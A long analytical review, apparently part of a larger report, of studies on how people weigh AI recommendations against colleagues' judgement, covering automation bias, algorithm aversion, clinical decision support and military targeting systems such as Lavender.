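It did test a language model as a facilitator. The model followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt quiet members or argue for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. It had no access to the ratings or the correct answer. It wrote to the whole group in one condition and privately to each member in the other. In both, 26 of 46 groups (57%) unanimously chose the right candidate.

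This is a large improvement, but it may not come entirely from better use of information. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain could therefore come from persuading the last member who disagreed. Groups that received private messages mentioned 1.9 of the private ratings, hardly more than groups without help, yet they did as well as groups with a shared facilitator, which mentioned 2.3. The experiment also can't show whether the summaries, the prompts or the devil's advocate caused the improvement, because the facilitator used all three.

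### AI as devil's advocate

There is less evidence that a devil's advocate alone improves decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model argued against the group's view in discussions that included a junior member. One junior participant felt less isolated, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on the groups' decisions seemed subtle, and another junior participant doubted it was worth the mental effort.

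*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways to help a low-ranking member who disagrees with a powerful majority. When the AI made its own counterarguments, the discussion broadened and the atmosphere improved. When it paraphrased the dissenter's messages to keep the dissenter anonymous, participants often felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. A better atmosphere may encourage people to share what they know, but it isn't evidence that they reached better decisions.

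Collins reports in *Improving deliberation*, a set of course notes, that results for human devil's advocates are mixed too. This isn't surprising, because an adviser who objects to every consensus will undermine correct conclusions as well as wrong ones, as the second opinions did in Lu's experiments. Giving group members distinct roles has a clearer purpose. Collins cites a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which labelling members as experts on particular matters helped bring out facts the others didn't have.

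### When everyone has seen the same output

Even a group that shares its facts freely can fail if every member has already seen the machine's answer. Suppose the machine misreads a scan, and each of three doctors, working separately, would have a 70% chance of reading it correctly. If they vote without seeing the machine's output, the majority will be wrong about 22% of the time. Now suppose all three see the wrong answer first and each has a 60% chance of following it. Even if they don't influence one another, the majority will follow the machine about 65% of the time, which is worse than one doctor deciding alone.

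Voting amplifies whatever most people are inclined to do. It filters out mistakes that only a minority would make, but when most people are likely to make a mistake, the group is even more likely to make it. Discussion could help if one doctor has a good argument against the machine's answer. It could also make the problem worse, because each doctor hears two colleagues repeat the answer and may take this as independent confirmation.

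The calculation suggests that at least some group members should record a judgement before seeing the machine's output. Festor's doctors all did this and mostly caught the unsafe doses, while Lu's film reviewers saw the AI's verdict from the start and did worse. But the two studies differed in almost every other way, and neither compared people who answered first with people who didn't.

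## Why does trust drift away from accuracy when recommendations conflict?

People can match their trust to a source's accuracy only if they find out how often the source is right. When a machine and a group of colleagues disagree, people often find out late or never which was right. They then judge the machine by other things, such as how often it agrees with them or how foolish its mistakes look. Even someone who knows which source is more accurate may not act on that knowledge, because checking takes effort and some mistakes are easier to defend than others.

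### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a consensus of colleagues is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, we expect:

| | Consensus right | Consensus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Machine wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The machine and the consensus disagree in 27 + 7 = 34 of 100 cases. Someone who never learns the truth and treats the consensus as correct will conclude that the machine is wrong 34% of the time, although its real error rate is 10%. The machine is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements (about 79%) that lower this person's trust in it.

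People who judge a machine's accuracy by how often it agrees with the group also overrate a machine that repeats the group's mistakes. Suppose a second machine gives the same answer as the consensus in 98 of 100 cases and corrects it in the other two. It is right only 72% of the time, but to these people it appears to be right 98% of the time, so it looks far better than the first machine. They therefore rely too little on a machine whose errors differ from the group's and too much on one that shares them.

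Agreement still carries some information. Someone who knew that the consensus was right 70% of the time, and that the errors were independent, could work back to the machine's true accuracy:

**machine's accuracy = (agreement rate − consensus error rate) ÷ (consensus accuracy − consensus error rate) = (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.90**

In practice, people rarely know either of these things.

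*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) provides a real example, though it compares an AI with individual clinicians rather than a consensus. The clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The AI was right in at least three quarters of these disagreements, but its error rate would be 38% if the clinicians' first diagnoses were taken as the truth. The clinicians did not take them as the truth, since they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the disagreements. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's and 32% of those where they rejected it.

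Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement in this way. They asked 301 US online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones where most people felt sure of their answers. Each worker saw predictions from one of three models, each of which was right on 14 of these 20 cases. One model matched the usual human answer on 40% of the 20 cases, another on 70% and the third on all of them. Workers weren't told whether they or the model had been right.

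The workers then judged ten harder cases, on which all three models made the same predictions. Those who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer significantly more often than those who had seen the least, by about half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar whether the model was right or wrong.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. People's reliance on the model then depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. In medicine, though, a program's accuracy figure may measure only its agreement with doctors.

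A later study, *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked 493 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. They switched between two equally accurate models so that the advice matched a worker's own answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement hardly changed how much workers relied on the model afterwards. More agreement did make them more confident in their predictions, but only if they had not seen the outcomes. Workers who had seen the outcomes relied on the model less, perhaps because it was right only about two thirds of the time.

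The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Fogliato's workers saw the disagreements on hard cases, where they had less reason to assume their own answers were right. They also read beforehand that the model was well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities matched how often people were rearrested. The extra confidence a group gains when a similar machine agrees with it could still do harm, by making the group less willing to listen to a dissenter.

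In two studies, professionals trusted AI advice more when it matched the judgement of their profession. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, asked 124 Dutch police officers where to intercept fleeing suspects. An AI recommended either the place that police experience would suggest or a different one. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers' trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted police experience and 4.9 when it didn't. Explaining the advice made no significant difference. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI advice on patient triage more when it matched expert judgement.

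Officers' average trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when the advice went against police experience, so Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Some loss of trust is reasonable. In the worked example, the machine is right in 63 of the 66 cases where it agrees with the consensus (95%) and in 79% of the cases where it doesn't. A well-calibrated person should therefore trust it less in a conflict, but should still follow it. Health Education England uses "rejection bias" for a worse response, dismissing a recommendation without proper thought because it contradicts clinical intuition.

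People may learn very little about an adviser's accuracy when they aren't told the right answers and can't judge by how often it agrees with them. In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students discussed four reasoning questions with a language model that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. In both cases, it agreed with the student's first answer on exactly two questions, so the amount of agreement didn't show which kind of model the student had. On a fifth question, the model argued against a correct answer that the student was confident in.

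When students had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded 67% of them to abandon a correct answer, and the model that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. Students who only had the conversations did not learn which model to trust. Even well-earned trust carries a risk, because the students persuaded by the previously accurate model had good reason to believe it when it misled them.

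### Errors that cost too much trust

People often forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's, as they did in Dietvorst's forecasting experiments. One explanation is that people expect machines to be consistent. A colleague who misreads a scan may have been tired, but a program that misreads it will probably do so again. The program's error is a good reason to distrust it on similar scans, but a poor reason to switch to a less accurate person for every scan.

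Mistakes on easy items damage trust more than mistakes on difficult ones. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid that either missed easy targets or failed only on difficult ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and they performed worse overall.

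These participants seem to have assumed that an aid that fails at an easy task must do worse at a hard one. This assumption usually holds for people, who tend to find the same things difficult. It is less reliable for software, which may misread a scan that any student could read and still outperform consultants on scans the consultants find hard.

People can also mistake their own errors for the machine's. Lu and Yin ran a third experiment with 402 people, none of whom learned how accurate the model was. Participants relied less on the model if it had disagreed with them on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where it agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat such disagreements as "obvious mistakes". Yet the model was right in half of the disagreements the researchers had planned for those cases. A confident panel may therefore treat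 a machine's most useful corrections as serious errors.

People punish machines more than humans for errors, which leads them to rely on machines too little, but this doesn't always outweigh their initial trust in machines. In the fourth experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Having a perfect record instead of a half-right one increased reliance on the models more than it increased reliance on the humans. This could mean that people punished the models more for errors or rewarded them more for success. In Bogert's photograph task, the algorithm's bad advice also seemed to sway people slightly more than the crowd's.

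Trust sometimes drops at a wrong recommendation before people know it is wrong, which can look like punishment for the error. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 health workers, mostly nurses, a series of imaginary patients with AI recommendations. The first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 out of 7 at the fifth. But participants rated their trust in each recommendation before they learned whether it was right, so they must have found the fifth one doubtful. Trust then tended to decline over the rest of that set, but not over the other.

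### The cost of checking

The more reliable a machine is, the less often a check catches an error. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always catches an error, and a missed error adds 100 minutes of later work. Checking saves time on average only if the machine is wrong more than 5% of the time. So people who check a reliable machine less are not necessarily careless.

Less checking can cancel most of the benefit of a better machine. If staff check 80% of the recommendations from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, two errors in every 100 recommendations reach patients. If they check only 5% of those from a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, 1.9 errors reach patients, even though the second machine makes a fifth as many.

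*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and also found automation bias in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. This challenges the common view that the bias mainly affects people who are multitasking. Their evidence is patchy, since few of the studies reported a statistical test against a group working without the machine.

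*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested whether workload affects automation bias. Participants prescribed drugs with software that sometimes gave a wrong alert or failed to flag a dangerous prescription. Depending on the condition, between 52% and 66% acted on a wrong alert, and participants also missed more dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to flag them. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Neither interruptions nor more complex prescribing tasks made automation bias worse, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Workload may matter less than many assume, although a task can be complex without its alerts being hard to check.

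People can be much better at telling right advice from wrong when the advice is easy to check. The first X-ray experiment by van Maanen and colleagues used the clearest fractures the researchers had, so participants could check the advice at a glance. Although they were lay people under time pressure, they agreed with 82% of the right advice and only 26% of the wrong advice.

Advice can also make people feel that they have checked when they haven't. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

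When checking recommendations takes a lot of time or effort, people usually rely too much on a reliable machine, but they can rely too little on one that often raises false alarms. *Deciding with the machine* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts over several weeks and now dismisses each new alert by reflex. Like a doctor who accepts every recommendation, this nurse has stopped looking at individual cases, and the two differ only in whether they accept or dismiss by default.

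Skipped checks also make it harder to notice when a machine gets worse. When colleagues have examined a case themselves, their disagreement with the machine is a useful warning. But if they have all accepted its answer to save time, their agreement will look like evidence that the machine is working well.

### Accountability and blame

A person may know exactly how accurate each source is and still choose the less accurate one because it is easier to defend. In the worked example, the machine is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements and the consensus in seven. Suppose a doctor gets five times as much blame for a mistake if she followed the machine against all her colleagues as she would if she had agreed with them. Over the 34 cases, siding with the machine leads to seven mistakes and 7 × 5 = 35 units of blame. Siding with her colleagues leads to 27 mistakes, almost four times as many, but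 only 27 units of blame, so a doctor who wants to minimize blame would side with them.

Here, fear of blame makes people rely too little on the machine, but it can also make them rely on it too much. If a hospital makes the program's recommendation its official procedure, a doctor who departs from it has to explain why, so she may follow it even when her colleagues have good reason to think it wrong.

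Experiments with mock jurors suggest that both pressures exist. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no similar protection. Doctors who overrule an AI to provide standard care may therefore be less safe from blame than they expect.

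Overruling a correct machine can look especially bad afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient suing the radiologist when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist can avoid that position by acting on every flag, but this means relying too much on the AI and ordering more unnecessary tests. Madanay's imaginary patients gave lower ratings to the radiologist who was less worried than the AI, which puts similar pressure on radiologists.

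In both experiments, people read short accounts of cases that had ended in harm. Real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses, and people don't sue when an unusual recommendation works. Doctors' decisions may also depend more on the blame they expect than on what jurors would actually do.

Accountability can reduce errors as well as distort decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. The effect probably depends on what people must answer for. Accountability for accuracy gives them a reason to check the machine. If they are instead judged on whether they followed procedure, they have a reason to go with whichever source the procedure favours.

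### When people's stated trust doesn't match what they do

Surveys of trust can miss all of this. In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, 59 nurses and nine doctors each assessed 21 imaginary patients. An AI gave a recommendation for each patient, which was right for ten and wrong for 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after giving these ratings.

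Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on the seven-point scale, after adjustment for other differences. But they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the right ones, so the trust ratings alone might have given too favourable a picture of their scepticism. Overall, they made the correct choice 66% of the time, compared with the 52% they would have scored by rejecting every recommendation.

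These averages don't show that people knowingly accepted bad advice. Someone who accepts any recommendation she trusts at 4 or above would accept both a typical right one that she rates 5 and a typical wrong one that she rates 4.2, even though she trusts the right one more. The figures come from a small pilot study with an AI that was wrong more than half the time, so they don't predict how often nurses accept bad advice at work. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, but leaving these out changes the results only slightly.

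The students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* showed a similar gap. In an experiment without feedback, they rated how often each model was wrong, averaging 3.0 out of 7 for the model that had always been right and 4.0 for the one that had always been wrong. But on the last question they adopted the two models' answers almost equally often, 90% and 89% of the time. In another experiment, where feedback had shown students that the bad model was wrong, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. On a question they had been unsure about, 61% still switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

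Opinions can also change while behaviour stays the same. When Lu and Yin told people that a model had been right 80% of the time, those who had often agreed with it still considered it more competent than the others did, but they did not rely on it more.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are separate ideas, but that studies measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a machine's advice. A study that measures both this way can't detect a gap between trust and behaviour.

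Trust ratings partly predict whether people will follow a recommendation. Selten's police officers were more likely to follow recommendations they rated as trustworthy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations, but that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A hospital that surveys its staff's trust in a program may therefore learn how often they will follow it, but not whether they will follow it in the right cases.

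## Do soldiers follow machine advice on targets?

Experiments on military personnel have mostly found them more cautious about targets proposed by a decision-support system than many writers on the law and ethics of war expect. Those writers expect soldiers to approve almost any target such a system proposes. In the largest experiment, people were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. But these experiments leave out much of what press reports from Gaza describe, such as pressure to approve large numbers of targets and blanket permission to use a system's output.

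### Reasons to expect deference, and reasons to doubt it

Armed forces want these systems largely for their speed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a report that in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that speed, cognitive bias and system errors can all distort human oversight. An article in War on the Rocks argues that human review turns into "checkbox compliance" as the time between detecting a target and striking it shrinks.

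In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two psychological reasons for this worry. People tend to save mental effort, and a recommendation gives them a ready-made answer. Following it can also spare them guilt, because if a strike kills the wrong people, an officer can feel that the machine and whoever authorised its use share the responsibility.

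Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume soldiers defer to machines without testing whether they do. These scholars also tend to overlook algorithm aversion, although people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Fear of blame can push doctors towards or away from a machine's advice, and it could do the same to officers.

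### Members of the public identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a judge-advisor experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then saw advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the advisor as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and randomized whether the advice was right.

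Participants changed their answer in 23% of the 80,158 rounds with advice. This figure understates the advice's influence, because people have little reason to change an answer that the adviser supports. If half of the advice was wrong, it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of how accurate those answers were, so participants changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements.

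The average participant had got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so relying on the algorithm was more reasonable than it may seem. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following even a bad adviser. People who did better in practice had more to lose, and they relied less on the algorithm. Those who got every practice round right switched their answer after its advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

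Participants switched their answers most often when the adviser was an extensively tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a partly trained person.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that the chance of switching after an algorithm's advice rose and then fell with AI background, their index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In a model fitted to 26,214 rounds with such advice, the predicted chance was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgement among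 those who know a lot.

The curve alone can't establish this, because it counts every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one. The people with the most AI background may just have been more stubborn. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence, because the share of their switches that were corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. Few people were near the top of the scale, though. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was 0.86.

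### West Point cadets on the same task

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the military because they saw no reason to expect the two to differ on such a simple task. Kahn and colleagues then checked this by giving the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

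The main analysis covers the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

| | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch on right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the first row automation bias and the second algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but just as likely to reject correct advice.

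The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals in both rows are too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm's advice in about 44% of rounds, we would expect about 519 trials in all, close to the 516 reported. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, close to the 1,592 reported. So the totals appear to include every easier round with the algorithm's advice, regardless of whether the advice was right or the participant already agreed with it.

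The first row therefore understates how often people followed wrong advice. If the advice was wrong in about half of the trials, cadets followed the wrong advice roughly 8% of the time and the public 18%. Kahn and colleagues' own model, fitted to 870 trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same figures: 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is real, at least on this task.

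The second row is less informative, because someone who had the right answer from the start had no reason to switch. Suppose that 258 of the cadets' trials came with right advice, and that their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. The cadet would then have already agreed with the algorithm in about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections, and would have kept a wrong answer in only about 30. The similar percentages in the two groups therefore don't show that they were equally averse to algorithms, or support the paper's conclusion that people were more prone to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Even those 30 rejections may not reflect distrust of the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in them.

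Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), with about 1,040 trials of each kind. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference (6.5% and 6.1%). In the public sample of 702, neither factor made a significant difference. Elsewhere the paper reports that cadets switched in 14% of 2,072 trials with advice, about twice as often as these figures imply, and it doesn't explain why. The difference between the cadets' rates is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

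In the experiment, the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the description of an adviser had no connection with accuracy. The cadets put more trust in advisers described as well tested, which makes sense outside the laboratory, but the result doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. Yet the cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see benefits in it.

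Skill could explain part of the result. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the public sample, so they were better able to recognise wrong advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not remove all of its effect.

The groups also differed in ways that the model doesn't account for. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That may be true, but people who have seen a chatbot confidently make a mistake could have learned to check machine advice without any military training. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets all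 attended one American academy, which had selected them for admission, so they may have differed from the public before their training began.

Researchers would get a clearer answer by testing cadets when they arrive and again after their training, alongside a similar group that doesn't receive it. Even then, the result might not apply to soldiers in general. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets have also not yet commanded anyone, and experienced officers may respond differently.

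### When the target is in plain view

In the aircraft task, a wrong recommendation had no consequences for anyone. The Australian Army funded a more realistic test, in which Dobos and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. The rules allowed them to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those produced by AI object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

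The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. In one of the two series of clips, the person held either a rifle or a camera, and which one it was mattered far more than the labels. On the usual reading of the published estimates for the sharper footage, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle and about 29% when it was a camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistaken shots, but there was no sign that they did.

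A small effect is still possible. In that same series, the best estimate was that correct labels had no effect, but the margin of error includes a rise or fall of a third or more in the odds of a correct decision. In the other series, the trainees were right about 95% of the time in the sharper footage, which left little room for the labels to help.

Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore the labels. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves to information from a machine.

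In another simulation, people deferred to a robot even though it had told them that it could make mistakes. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 civilians a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time.

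In the roughly 810 disagreements, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. These figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they were not following the robot blindly. Those who felt surer of their first answer were also more likely to keep it. But because most first answers were right, reversing so often made participants much less accurate.

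The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate a cause, but it seems especially relevant that the Australian trainees could see the person while they decided, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. Someone who approves targets from an intelligence database may have even less to go on, because the evidence was gathered elsewhere and the system has already combined it.

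### A replica of a working system

For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged possible strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the human officers. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reproduces the paper's abstract, this was three pieces of source data for each strike.

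The wider gap in the riskier strikes could have appeared even if people trusted the machine just as much when more lives were at stake. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts identify targets correctly 90% of the time and the system 85% of the time. If few civilians are nearby and she requires 80% certainty, she will approve a strike on either source's recommendation. If many are nearby and she requires 88%, she will approve it only on the analysts' recommendation. Her trust in each source is the same in both cases, but the five-point difference affects her decision only in the second.

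Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The preference for human officers can't rule out automation bias, since the same person can show both. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and count how many of those people approve.

For the same reason, closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations. The extra detail could save lives if it helps officers recognise a bad target, but if it only makes the machine's information as persuasive as a colleague's, they may approve more strikes without choosing them any better.

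### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of soldiers using a system that recommends targets is an investigation that the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published in April 2024. It covered Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify people to kill in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). The NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

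Longreads (2024) summarises the investigation's central claims. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp". Staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just enough to confirm that the target was male.

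The Israeli military disputes this account. The Conversation quotes it as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* adds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, because in both, the system combines data before a person looks at the result. They differ on how much analysis follows. A rule requiring a full examination doesn't show how long people spent on it in practice.

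Kahn and colleagues go further and call the reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a later Washington Post investigation to argue that the military's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders chose to require. The original claim of 20-second approvals rests on anonymous testimony, so it can't establish how common they were.

Even if the claim is accurate, a quick approval doesn't prove automation bias. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste to automation bias, pressure to produce and approve many targets, and tired analysts. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. One person could review those 50 in about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need 25 hours at half an hour each. A unit without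 enough reviewers would have to hurry or leave targets unreviewed, whatever its members thought of the machine.

Orders can have the same effect. If commanders tell staff to accept every target above a certain score, sceptical and trusting analysts will approve the same list. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standard procedures that require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, whoever wrote the procedure made the mistake, and testing individual soldiers for automation bias would not reveal it.

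The press reports and *Black Box Warfare* could therefore both be right. The experiments show what people tend to do when they are free to choose and only the source of the information changes, but not what the same people would do with the fortieth target of a shift, or with a superior waiting for an answer. Another reader, commenting on Schneier on Security, asks whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. An officer might take more care over a hypothetical strike in a study than over a routine one in a war.

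Some research does include working conditions such as time pressure and fatigue. The aircraft experiments limited the time for the first identification. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept trained US military personnel awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats on the sea floor, and analysed data from 36 of them. In three of four sessions, software highlighted possible targets, but it missed some and raised some false alarms. Participants' detection accuracy held steady across those three sessions, but they trusted the software less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The software's accuracy did not change, so the fall in trust might have come from tiredness or from repeated experience of its mistakes, which increased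 together. Long hours did not make these operators trust the software more, but the study did not test them under pressure to approve a strike.

Participants in all of these experiments also knew when advice came from a machine, but commanders may not. The NZ Herald reports that intelligence reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether the information came from human analysts or from AI. Officers who would hesitate to strike on advice from a machine can't act on that reluctance if they don't know the source.

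## How does trust differ between juniors, staff and commanders?

Military commanders rarely use a decision-support system themselves. Their staff officers, who specialise in areas such as intelligence, operations and supply, gather information, work out possible plans (known as courses of action) and recommend one. The commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. A machine's recommendation may therefore pass through a junior analyst and several staff officers before it reaches the commander, and these people may not all trust it equally.

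Surveys suggest that cadets trust military AI more than senior officers do. Medical researchers have measured how doctors act on AI advice. Some studies find that experienced doctors follow it slightly less than their juniors do, and others find no difference. The people in all this research judged a system or its output directly, but a commander may receive advice through a staff, and the main accounts of how that works rely on argument and testimony.

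### What senior officers say they trust

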